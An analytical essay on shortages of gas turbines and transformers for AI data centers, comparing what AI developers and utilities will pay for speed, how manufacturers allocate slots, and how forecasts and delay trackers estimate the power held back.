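A developer that expects revenue of $12 billion a year forgoes $6 billion by opening six months late. The lost profit depends on whether the developer has already bought the chips. If the chips are sitting in finished halls, the developer saves only about $0.3 billion on electricity and loses about $5.7 billion in profit. This assumes the chips will be outdated on the same date regardless of when they start running.

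A developer that can delay buying the chips and paying all other costs loses only half a year's profit. The table shows that loss for different revenues and chip lifetimes.

| Yearly revenue | Chips last three years | Epoch AI's main estimate | Chips last seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | Saves $2.5 billion | Saves $0.25 billion | Loses $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | Saves $1.5 billion | Loses $0.75 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
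| $12 billion | Saves $0.5 billion | Loses $1.75 billion | Loses $2.5 billion |

If the chips last three years, the campus loses money even with $12 billion a year in revenue, so opening late reduces the loss. A developer who expected that would have no financial reason to pay extra for speed. Developers' willingness to outbid other buyers therefore depends on optimism about AI revenue and chip lifetimes, and it could disappear quickly if either forecast worsened.

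At $12 billion of annual revenue and Epoch AI's main cost estimate, each week of delay costs about $67 million. That is more than the $40 million price of all five substation transformers on the example campus, so paying double for them would be worthwhile if they came a week sooner and nothing else was late. At the $500 per kilowatt assumed earlier, turbines and generators for 1,000 MW would cost as much as seven or eight weeks of delay, or a little over two weeks if the chips were already installed. According to GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026), the company can currently sell about $300 million of electrical equipment for each gigawatt of data center, which is less than 1% of Bernstein's building cost.

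These figures are for 1 GW of computing equipment. The example campus draws 1 GW including cooling, so its revenue and costs would be about 12% lower.

### Why utilities bid less

Most American utilities have a local monopoly, and a state regulator sets their prices. The regulator lets them recover their costs from customers and earn a return on the money shareholders have invested. CRA puts that return at around 10% a year, a fraction of what the big technology companies earn, and concludes that utilities have much less reason to build quickly.

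Suppose a utility builds a 1,000 MW gas plant for $2 billion and shareholders provide half the money. At a 10% return, they earn $100 million a year, so a six-month delay puts off about $50 million of profit. The AI developer in the example above loses $1.75 billion over the same six months. The utility will probably collect most of its $50 million later because the plant will run for decades, whereas the developer's chips will be outdated in a few years.

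A utility's shareholders can earn a return on a more expensive plant too, so a high price doesn't necessarily hurt them. Any objection is likely to come from the regulator, on behalf of customers. If the regulator decides the utility overpaid or bought a turbine too early, it can stop the utility from charging customers for some of the cost. Utilities therefore gather demand forecasts and competing offers before they commit, which can take many months, while a developer's board can approve a purchase in days.

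Utilities also have a duty to serve everyone in their territory. If a town's substation transformer becomes expensive to replace, the utility must still supply the town, so it will usually pay the higher price or keep the old unit running longer.

Reserving turbines is especially hard on small utilities. Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement*, a draft filed with the regulator in Prince Edward Island, Canada, covers two 50 MW turbines from ProEnergy, whose machines Crusoe also plans to use. Maritime Electric would pay a $6.24 million deposit within two business days of signing and provide a bank guarantee for another $6.24 million. If the companies had not signed a full purchase contract by June 15, 2026, for any reason, ProEnergy would keep the deposit and collect the guarantee.

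A slow regulatory decision could therefore cost the island's customers $12.5 million and leave them with no turbines. A 100 MW AI data hall earning $12 million per megawatt a year makes that much in less than four days. The draft also favors the seller, ProEnergy, which makes no promise about the delivery date and would only have to return the deposit if it pulled out. Maritime Electric could not negotiate with another turbine supplier in the meantime.

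### How manufacturers choose customers

Siemens Energy reserved turbine capacity for utilities and national power programs, even though it could have sold more to data-center developers willing to pay extra for speed, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*. The company wanted to avoid depending on one kind of customer. "No business grows all the time," said Karim Amin, who runs its gas services business. Siemens Energy has an incentive to tell utilities this, but its customer mix is consistent with the claim. Data centers make up about 25% of its turbine demand, and conventional uses such as utilities make up about 60%.

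Amin also wants customers who will need maintenance for decades. He expects about 87 GW of recent orders to bring in €35 billion of service work over more than 20 years, or about €400 million per gigawatt. A developer that runs its turbines for five years and then keeps them as backup might buy only a quarter as much service per gigawatt. To make up the other €300 million (about $345 million), Siemens Energy would have to charge the developer nearly 70% more for turbines priced at $500 million per gigawatt. The premium would be smaller if the company valued future income less than immediate cash.

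Some AI developers could afford that, since it equals the cost of about five weeks of delay in the example above. The loss of service work is therefore only part of the explanation, and fear of another collapse in orders, like those of 2002 and 2017, probably matters more.

Manufacturers also favor customers who order the same design repeatedly, because engineers can reuse drawings and the factory can plan further ahead. This helps large utilities and large developers, which can secure a regular share of production through framework agreements. A buyer who needs one transformer has to take a production slot they have not reserved.

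The highest bidder also needs technical approval, because a transformer that connects to a utility's lines has to meet that utility's specifications. The utility's engineers normally review the design and test results. A developer can buy the transformer and hand it over for the utility to install, which avoids waiting for the utility to get its spending approved. But if the utility rejects the design, the developer may own an $8 million transformer that can't be used anywhere else. Utilities usually earn no return on equipment a customer has paid for, so they have less to gain from this arrangement than from buying the transformer themselves.

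### Deposits and resale

GE Vernova's turbine customers have often put down 20 to 25% of the contract price to hold a slot, according to the company's *BofA Global Industrials Conference 2026* (2026). On a $500 million order, that is $100 million to $125 million, which the buyer may pay before hiring a construction company or arranging a fuel supply. Siemens Energy typically charges 10 to 15% to hold a slot for about six months. SupplyChainBrain reports that more than 90% of Siemens Energy's reservations become contracts. This suggests that deposits of this size discourage most buyers who aren't serious.

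Buyers can sometimes reserve equipment and still have manufacturers compete for the order. *Ensuring Project Deadlines Are Met Through Timely Turbine Reservation*, by the engineering consultancy Fichtner, describes buyers agreeing on reservations as part of a competitive tender. This should suit utilities, because they can show the regulator that they compared offers before paying a deposit.

A buyer who no longer needs a slot may be able to sell it at a profit, as in the public deal described earlier. Resale can move a turbine from a stalled project to one that is ready. But it rewards people who reserve turbines with no plan to use them, and their reservations make the queue look longer.

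Manufacturers can limit this trade. Under the Maritime Electric draft, neither company could transfer its rights without the other's written consent. A manufacturer has good reason to withhold consent when prices are rising, because it can take back the slot and resell it at the higher price. At the start of 2026, GE Vernova's reservations were priced on average 10 to 20 percentage points above its existing firm orders.

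Speculators were active in an earlier turbine boom, when buyers traded machines still on order, according to Modern Power Systems' *Demand prompts marriages of convenience*. Some recent buyers have instead bought existing machines. The power producer Hallador, for example, bought unused equipment outside the manufacturers' queue in 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Hallador's purchase didn't delay anyone waiting for a new turbine, whereas reselling an order only changes who gets the next one.

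### Deals on both sides

Duke Energy, which serves 8.6 million electricity customers in five states, agreed in April 2025 to buy up to 11 gas turbines from GE Vernova (Tomich, 2025, *Duke Energy inks gas turbine deal with GE Vernova*). Duke said these were in addition to eight of GE Vernova's large 7HA turbines that it had recently secured. If each produces about 400 MW, all 19 turbines would total 7.6 GW, or more than seven months of GE Vernova's output at its early-2026 rate. The power company NextEra Energy had made a similar agreement three months before Duke's.

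Few AI developers have publicly bought anything comparable from GE Vernova. Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative turbines, totaling a few hundred megawatts, but placed its larger order with Boom. Chevron's order for turbines to supply Microsoft is closer in scale, but Chevron is an oil company. Big technology companies do contract directly with GE Vernova, according to its *2025 Investor Update* (2025), though the company didn't name the buyers or give the size of each contract. GE Vernova expected the last quarter of 2025 to be its largest yet for electrical equipment orders from these companies.

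Duke's purchase also shows how utilities can benefit from the rush. Duke said GE Vernova could supply the turbines because the manufacturer was expanding its Greenville factory to meet demand from new and existing customers. Demand from AI had helped to justify that expansion, and Duke, which signed early, got turbines from it.

### Have AI developers outbid utilities?

Data centers so far appear to account for a minority of the large gas turbine capacity under contract. In August 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract, Siemens Energy 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW of its largest models, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. If data centers' 20% share at GE Vernova and 25% share at Siemens Energy apply to those totals, they hold about 40 of the two companies' 185 GW.

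Data centers' share at GE Vernova was also about 20% in April, according to GE Vernova (2026), so it showed no clear rise in three months, though rounding could hide a large change. If the true share rose from 18% to 22%, data centers accounted for almost half of the 16 GW GE Vernova added. In January, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected a bigger shift. He said technology companies could make up 25% of the customer base in 2026, up from 10% in 2025, according to Energy Central's *AI Boom Shifts the Mix of GE Vernova’s Customers, CEO Says* (2026).

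Data centers directly ordered about 20% of the gas turbine capacity that GE Vernova had under contract in mid-2026, which makes other buyers wait longer. At its planned rate of expansion, the company would need 4.8 years to build all 116 GW under contract, or about four years to build the roughly 93 GW that would remain without the direct data-center orders. Those orders therefore add about nine months to a new buyer's wait. AI's full effect is larger because utilities are also ordering turbines partly to supply data centers, but some of the factory expansion might not have happened without AI.

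Utilities and AI developers also tend to want different machines. More than half of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract is for its largest and most efficient turbines, which suit a utility planning to run a plant for 30 years. Nearly all data centers that plan to generate their own power have chosen smaller machines. A utility that needs small turbines quickly, like Maritime Electric, competes more directly with AI developers.

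Competition looks stronger for electrical equipment. GE Vernova took more than $5 billion of orders for it from data centers in the first half of 2026, more than double the amount for all of 2025. Data centers made up about 36% of the company's electrical orders in that half, and about 43% in the second quarter. Output is growing much more slowly. The company expects to ship about 10,500 units of air-insulated switchgear in 2026, 17% more than in 2025. Some customers will have to wait longer, though GE Vernova's totals don't show whether those will be utilities or other data-center developers.

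American demand is also drawing on factories abroad. In the same six months, GE Vernova booked $800 million of transformer orders from American customers that its factories around the world will fill. Unless those factories expand, customers in other countries will get less of their output.

Poorer countries are still ordering equipment. According to GE Vernova (2026), the company signed turbine agreements in Vietnam in late 2025 and a very large electrical equipment contract in Iraq. But lists of signed contracts leave out buyers who gave up. Large deposits are particularly hard on borrowers with weak credit, who pay higher interest rates. Financing a $125 million deposit with a turbine maker for five years costs about $35 million in interest at 5% a year, but about $95 million at 12%.

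Rich countries can also end up late in the queue. After long delays, Germany planned to begin auctions in September 2026 to support 9 GW of new gas plants. By June, the big turbine makers were largely booked through the end of the decade, and customers in Europe had begun paying reservation fees. The government's slow decision explains some of the wait, but German electricity users may still pay more because data-center developers ordered first.

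Housing competes less directly with AI for equipment. Most houses need small single-phase transformers, which were scarce before the AI boom and which large data centers hardly use. Apartment buildings and shops often need the same three-phase units as data centers, but Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the biggest data-center operators will need only a small fraction of these. AI could still raise the price of steel and copper for everyone, but it is unlikely to be the main reason a housing development can't get a transformer.

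### Should government decide who goes first?

The case for priority rules is that bids reflect what buyers can pay, but not everything that depends on the equipment. If a transformer fails and a hospital is left relying on one old unit, a second failure would harm patients who have no part in the sale. Putting emergency replacements first would delay other buyers only slightly. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has a backlog of 250. If later emergency orders take 5% of output, everyone else waits about seven weeks longer. If officials broadened the definition of "emergency" to cover a third of output, the wait for other buyers would grow from two and a half years to more than three and a half.

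Broad rules would also be hard to apply fairly, since utilities, chip factories, military bases and AI companies could all claim to be essential. A manufacturer that expected officials to reassign its production slots would also find it harder to collect the deposits that pay for expansion. Market allocation avoids these problems and directly rewards manufacturers for producing more, but it also passes high prices on to utility customers, who had no say in the bidding.

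Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the federal government can already require companies to fill certain contracts before others, for example by putting domestic customers ahead of foreign ones. In March 2026, President Trump gave the Department of Energy the authority to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Officials using this power don't have to favor utilities. An administration that considers AI vital to national security could put a data center first, or delay a poorer country's turbine so that an American buyer gets one sooner.

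Trump's April determinations rely on a different part of the law, Title III, which lets the government pay for more supply. Factories that make turbines and transformers could be eligible, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects*. But ENR reported that month that the department had not yet named any projects or funding. The Federation of American Scientists said the money could come from whatever remained of a $1 billion appropriation or from future budgets. Congress had also given the department $375 million for domestic supply of transformers and other grid components, but the law may allow that money to be spent only on supporting work such as analysis.

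A strategic reserve would help after a storm, an attack or a series of failures, but filling it now would make the shortage worse. Fifty large transformers at $8 million each would cost $400 million, slightly more than that entire $375 million. Buying them in a single year would also add demand equal to about 7% of the large units sold in the American market in 2019. Under NIAC's proposal, the government would buy only when factories had spare capacity. This would avoid worsening the shortage but wouldn't help buyers already in the queue.

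## How much data-center power the shortages have held back

Late equipment has delayed some data centers, but total data-center power has kept growing quickly. A rough calculation from project trackers suggests that equipment delays kept about 0.8 GW from opening by the end of 2025 and may keep back 2 to 3 GW by the end of 2026. The effect could be larger, because trackers miss projects whose owners planned for a long wait from the start.

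Trackers measure delays by comparing each site's opening date with the date its developer announced, which is often too optimistic. A better measurement would compare the opening date with the date the site would have opened if every transformer and turbine had arrived on time.

### How the forecasts treat equipment

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether companies could keep quadrupling the computing used to train the largest AI models each year, and found that power would probably limit them before chips did. By 2030, a single campus might get 1 to 5 GW, and a company that spread one training run across many American sites might get 2 to 45 GW.

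That calculation takes almost no account of transformers. The study mentions that a new one can take up to two years to arrive, but it bases power supply on existing forecasts from utilities and independent analysts. It also assumes that developers can build gas plants in under two years. By mid-2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the minimum construction time at about four years, because waits for gas turbines and step-up transformers had each grown from about 18 months to three or four years.

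Even so, the study's estimate that American AI data centers would have about 30 GW by 2030 now looks too low. AI data centers worldwide reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the United States has a large share of them. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues.

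Epoch AI has also become less worried about power. In December 2025 four of its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky's main reason is that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably pay for the power. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up. But the argument doesn't include a model of how many turbines or transformers the factories can make. One developer can pay to move up the queue, but the factory won't ship more turbines that year even if every developer pays more.

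The International Energy Agency's April 2025 forecast of data-center electricity use relied heavily on chip supply, with expected shipments of AI servers a key input for its near-term projections, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. A year later, despite booming investment, the agency kept its 2030 forecast close to the earlier one, at 950 TWh. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists turbines and transformers among these bottlenecks, along with chips, grid connections and approvals.

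In November 2026 the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* raised the figure slightly, to 1,000 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency again listed power equipment as one of several limits. In its warning about the grid, the agency said that fewer than 100 planned projects would together draw as much power as the United Kingdom at its peak, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

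| Forecast | Result for 2030 | Role of power equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 to 45 GW for one American training run | Transformer waits mentioned but not modeled |
| IEA, April 2025, in PV Tech | World data-center demand more than doubles | Server shipments were a key input |
| IEA, April 2026 | 950 TWh worldwide | One of several reasons to expect no faster growth |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 100 GW for American AI | Not modeled; the figure continues a trend |
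| IEA, November 2026 | 1,000 TWh worldwide | Listed as a limit beside chips and grid connections |

None of these forecasts gives a separate figure for equipment, but the IEA's growth rates suggest how much slowing it expects from all causes. Demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), while reaching 1,000 TWh in 2030 requires growth of less than 16% a year. At 20% a year, demand would reach about 1,200 TWh by then. The 200 TWh difference equals about 23 GW running constantly. Equipment shortages can account for only part of it, because growth rates usually fall as an industry gets bigger, and chips and grid connections are also scarce.

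### What developers have built

Data-center growth since 2024 doesn't look like it has hit a fixed limit. Data centers' electricity use rose by a little under 80 TWh in 2025, or about 9 GW of average load. The record size for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Virginia and Texas alone should add about 7 GW of data-center demand in 2026, based on forecasts by 451 Research in S&P Global (2026).

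Progress looks much slower when compared with plans. Stargate, OpenAI's group of American data-center projects, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie finding that developers were actively working on only a third of the 241 GW of data-center capacity they had disclosed.

The other two-thirds is not a measure of how much power the shortages held back. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that by April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. They dismiss 311 GW of data-center demand in Texas as "phantom". Many of the developers had no financing, no customer and no equipment on order, so faster transformer deliveries would not have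 helped them.

### What the delay trackers measure

Sightline Climate, a research firm, tracks large data centers from announcement to opening. Developers planned to open 110 in 2025, but 26% were late and about another 10% had their target dates quietly revised, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

Sightline Climate (2026) expected 2026 to be worse. It counted at least 16 GW due that year in roughly 140 projects worldwide, and forecast that 30 to 50% of the capacity would not be ready by the end of the year. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that only 5 GW was under construction in February and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) attributes the delays to power constraints, community opposition and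 shortages of grid equipment.

Sightline's construction data suggest even more delays than it forecast. Up to 11 GW of the year's capacity showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. If nobody had started work on that 11 GW by late February, hardly any of it could open by December, and more than two-thirds of the year's capacity would be late. Sightline presumably expected some of these projects to be further along than the public evidence showed.

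By April, news outlets were reporting that developers had delayed or canceled half of the American data centers due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, traced the claim to a Bloomberg article based on Sightline's data. According to that article, about 12 GW was due in the United States, with 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis found from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW.

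Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's sample leans toward publicly announced giant projects, often from inexperienced developers. One example is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for North American sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that developers rent out.

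SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline's, but SemiAnalysis's satellite count is still better evidence of how much is under construction. A stable forecast doesn't mean that shortages have had little effect. If SemiAnalysis already knew that a site would wait until 2028 for a transformer, it would have put the site in its 2028 figures from the start, and the wait would never appear as a revision.

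### Two late projects and one fast one

The cloud company Nebius rents a data center in New Jersey from a developer called DataOne, which had never built one in the United States before. In March 2025 DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. An executive later wrote that late deliveries from a few suppliers had extended the schedule to six months.

Installing the equipment then took much longer than putting up the building. In mid-December, satellite images showed crews still fitting the cooling machines for the second 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the 50 MW in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. Late deliveries therefore explain about two months of a six- or seven-month delay. At the end of 2025, the site was running about 25 MW of the 100 MW DataOne had promised by then.

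Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is far bigger and later. It was originally planned to start operating in the last quarter of 2026. Equipment was uncertain from the beginning. The application for one of its two power plants listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase". But permits and a pipeline did more to delay the project. State regulators doubted that the turbines could stay under their pollution limits before Oracle switched to fuel cells.

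The fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline contract required service by August 15, 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May federal regulators began a full review because the developer lacked a required sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their estimate for first power to 2029, while Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. The 2029 estimate is later than Holbrook and colleagues' estimate, but on either estimate, having enough turbines would not have opened the campus on time.

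xAI's first data center in Memphis is the best-known fast project. xAI brought 140 MW online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Besides its mobile generators, an existing warehouse saved it time. A 140 MW site also needs far less equipment than a 1,000 MW campus. xAI showed that a rich and impatient developer can avoid the queue for large equipment, though air permits and the limited supply of rental turbines make this hard to copy.

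### Which delays come from equipment?

A developer may report a "power constraint" that is really an equipment shortage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise, say, 500 MW in 2027 and later change the date to 2029 because they can't get main transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The data center's owner sees only that the utility is late. A tracker that lists power and equipment as separate causes will therefore undercount equipment shortages.

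Delays can also be wrongly blamed on shortages. For example, a developer who ordered switchgear six months too late can blame the manufacturer, even if it delivered on the agreed date.

| Cause | Example | Would on-time electrical equipment have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Utility moves a connection from 2027 to 2029 for lack of transformers and breakers | Yes, unless other grid upgrades were also late |
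| Grid studies and new lines | Connection waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas | Rarely, because the grid takes longer |
| Permits | Project Jupiter's power plants and pipeline | No |
| Labor and installation | DataOne's cooling machines in New Jersey | Only if late parts held up the crews |
| Finance and customers | Campuses announced without either | No |
| Chips | Server redesigns at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas | No |

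Grid studies can take years before anyone installs a transformer. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the main problem is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid, rather than a lack of energy. Grid operators must determine how each new project will change the flow of power and who pays for upgrades. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind, solar and batteries as well as data centers. It estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects.

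Permitting accounted for 29% of changes to project milestones for new power plants in PJM, the largest American grid operator, between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of PJM projects that had signed connection agreements, mostly because of permits, supply delays or financing. These figures cover power plants rather than data centers, but a late power plant can leave a data center without electricity.

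Chips can delay a project even when the power is ready. Core Scientific told investors about permitting problems at its Denton site and said it had to redesign the site after NVIDIA changed its GB200 servers. It later also blamed weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer added to the delay, which would make power equipment one of several causes.

OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene because it didn't want to add to a site built around NVIDIA's Blackwell chips when a newer generation was coming, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026). On that account, the expansion doesn't count as capacity lost to transformer shortages.

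### A rough estimate of the power held back

Sightline's figures imply that developers completed about 5.5 GW of large projects in 2025, since the 16 GW planned for 2026 was nearly three times that amount. If 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late, developers had planned about 7.4 GW (5.5 ÷ 0.74) and fell short by 1.9 GW. In Uptime Institute's survey, more than 40% of operators named manufacturing or equipment delays as a cause of late projects. If equipment caused 40% of the shortfall, it held back about 0.8 GW.

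The same method gives 1.9 to 3.2 GW for the end of 2026, which is 40% of the 4.8 to 8 GW that Sightline expected to be late. That estimate is probably too high if many of those projects were never realistic. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because Sightline's 26% is a share of projects rather than capacity, and few of Uptime's respondents build AI campuses.

Both figures leave out waits that developers planned for. Suppose the world would otherwise add 15 GW a year, but long lead times make every developer schedule its project six months later. At any given time, 7.5 GW less would be running, but no tracker would count any project as late because each would open on schedule.

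This hidden delay may be small for experienced developers, who can do other work while they wait for equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years. A transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive won't delay that project if the developer orders it in the first year. A developer who can't pay a deposit until the permits arrive has much less time to spare.

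### Can factories supply enough for the IEA's forecast?

Growth from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030 would raise data centers' annual electricity use by 515 TWh. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 59 GW of additional average load, or nearly 12 GW added each year. If new data centers average 80% of their peak power, the world must be able to meet about 14.7 GW more peak demand each year.

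GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 GW of gas turbines a year by late 2026. If Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have the same ratio of output to contracts as GE Vernova, based on the contract figures given earlier, the three companies will make about 38 GW a year.

| Share of turbines going to data centers | Turbine capacity per year | Share of the 14.7 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 GW | 52% |
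| 25% | 9.5 GW | 65% |
| 40% | 15.2 GW | 103% |
| 50% | 19 GW | 129% |

If data centers keep their current share of 20 to 25%, large turbines could supply between half and two-thirds of the new demand, with none kept as spares. At GE Vernova's early-2026 rate of about 3 GW a quarter, they could supply closer to a third. If installation takes 18 months, a turbine that ships after mid-2029 may not be supplying power by the end of 2030.

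Gas turbines don't have to supply all the extra electricity data centers need. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the world's renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year. Data centers need about 103 TWh more each year, roughly a tenth of that. But total demand should grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centers will have to share the new supply with factories, cars and air conditioners. Much of the new supply will also come from solar panels, which produce nothing at night.

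Smaller generators will provide some of the rest. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centers with 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That would cover 20 to 37% of the five-year increase in peak demand, though this capacity includes some of the turbines in the table.

Spare grid capacity could make an even bigger difference. Duke University's estimate for the United States is 76 GW if new customers occasionally cut their use. That is slightly more than the 74 GW of peak demand that the IEA's forecast implies worldwide. CFR's *America may not need massive energy build-out* gives a figure of roughly 100 GW from the same research.

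Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that the American grid's spare capacity is close to zero and will turn negative in 2027, while Duke found room for more data centers. SemiAnalysis counts the plants available at the hour of highest demand, after setting aside a reserve for breakdowns. Duke counts unused capacity in all the other hours, so only flexible data centers can use it.

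Transformers look less scarce than turbines in this calculation. At a power factor of 0.95, an extra 14.7 GW needs about 15,500 MVA of transformers at each stage where the voltage changes. Three stages between the power plant and the computer hall would need about 46,000 MVA a year. Rystad Energy expected new factories opening in 2026 to add nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity, more than four times as much.

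Those factories serve every kind of customer, and many can't make the largest units. If the new load were built like the 1,000 MW campus, with five 300 MVA transformers per campus, it would need about 74 such units a year worldwide. American buyers alone bought about 750 transformers above 100 MVA in 2019. The industry can probably make 74 more a year, but a developer may still wait years for the first one.

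The IEA lowered its forecast partly because equipment was scarce, so finding that factories can meet that forecast is partly circular. The forecast may also be much too low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data-center additions in the United States alone to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. Supplying 84 GW in one year would take more than twice the combined output assumed for the three big turbine makers, and about 420 large transformers.

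They still expect most of that capacity to open, with more than half of it running on its own generators. American grids are adding only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all customers, including less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027. The country added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year from 2000 to 2010, according to Epoch AI. It can't yet repeat that pace, partly because of the waits for turbines and transformers and partly because utilities, permits and contractors are slow.

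### A firm cap, a delay or a minor constraint?

People who think power is a firm cap argue that chips are useless without it and that money can't create a grid connection. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, came close to this view. It reported that the big cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, and that new data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years. But the argument is about electricity as a whole, and much of that wait comes from power lines and studies.

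The evidence suggests that equipment shortages alone have not put a firm cap on data-center power. Developers have used piston engines and fuel cells instead of large turbines, and the Abilene site ran on temporary transformers until the permanent ones arrived. SemiAnalysis found that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy "proved far easier than many had feared".

Prices for places in the turbine queue also suggest that the shortage is not a firm cap on data-center power. In the one public resale described earlier, the buyer paid 16% more than the original contract price. On turbines worth $500 million per gigawatt, that is $80 million, not much more than the $67 million that one week of delay costs an AI developer. If buyers had no alternative, they would pay far more to get a turbine a year early. However, one deal is weak evidence, and the seller may have accepted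 a low price to sell quickly.

The IEA's position is closer to the second view, that shortages delay projects and raise costs but most of the capacity eventually opens. This explains why total power keeps growing while individual projects fall behind schedule. It is also consistent with small turbines burning extra fuel and utilities moving connection dates by two years.

Ostrovsky, as well as Knuhtsen and colleagues, are closer to the third view, that equipment is a minor constraint for anyone with money and experience. That is probably true of the biggest cloud companies, which order transformers before they start building and hold land in many places. They can also buy from Chinese manufacturers, although President Trump's August 2026 order may end that. Smaller developers and utilities have fewer options. The second view therefore seems to describe the industry as a whole best, although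 the third seems to fit its richest companies better.

Records of when each campus's building, grid connection, electrical equipment and chips were ready would help settle the question. Shortages matter a great deal if transformers or turbines usually came last, and much less if that equipment usually sat in storage waiting for electricians or permits. Large numbers of chips in warehouses beside finished buildings would support the view that shortages put a firm cap on data-center power, provided the chips were waiting for equipment and not for a power line.

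The new factories will provide another test of whether equipment shortages cap data-center growth or mostly delay it. Siemens Energy should begin making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output again in 2028. If shortages impose a firm cap, data-center openings should rise roughly in step with equipment deliveries. If they mostly cause delays, many late data centers should open as the queues shorten, and growth should then slow. If waits for transformers fall by a year and data centers open no faster, something else was holding them up.
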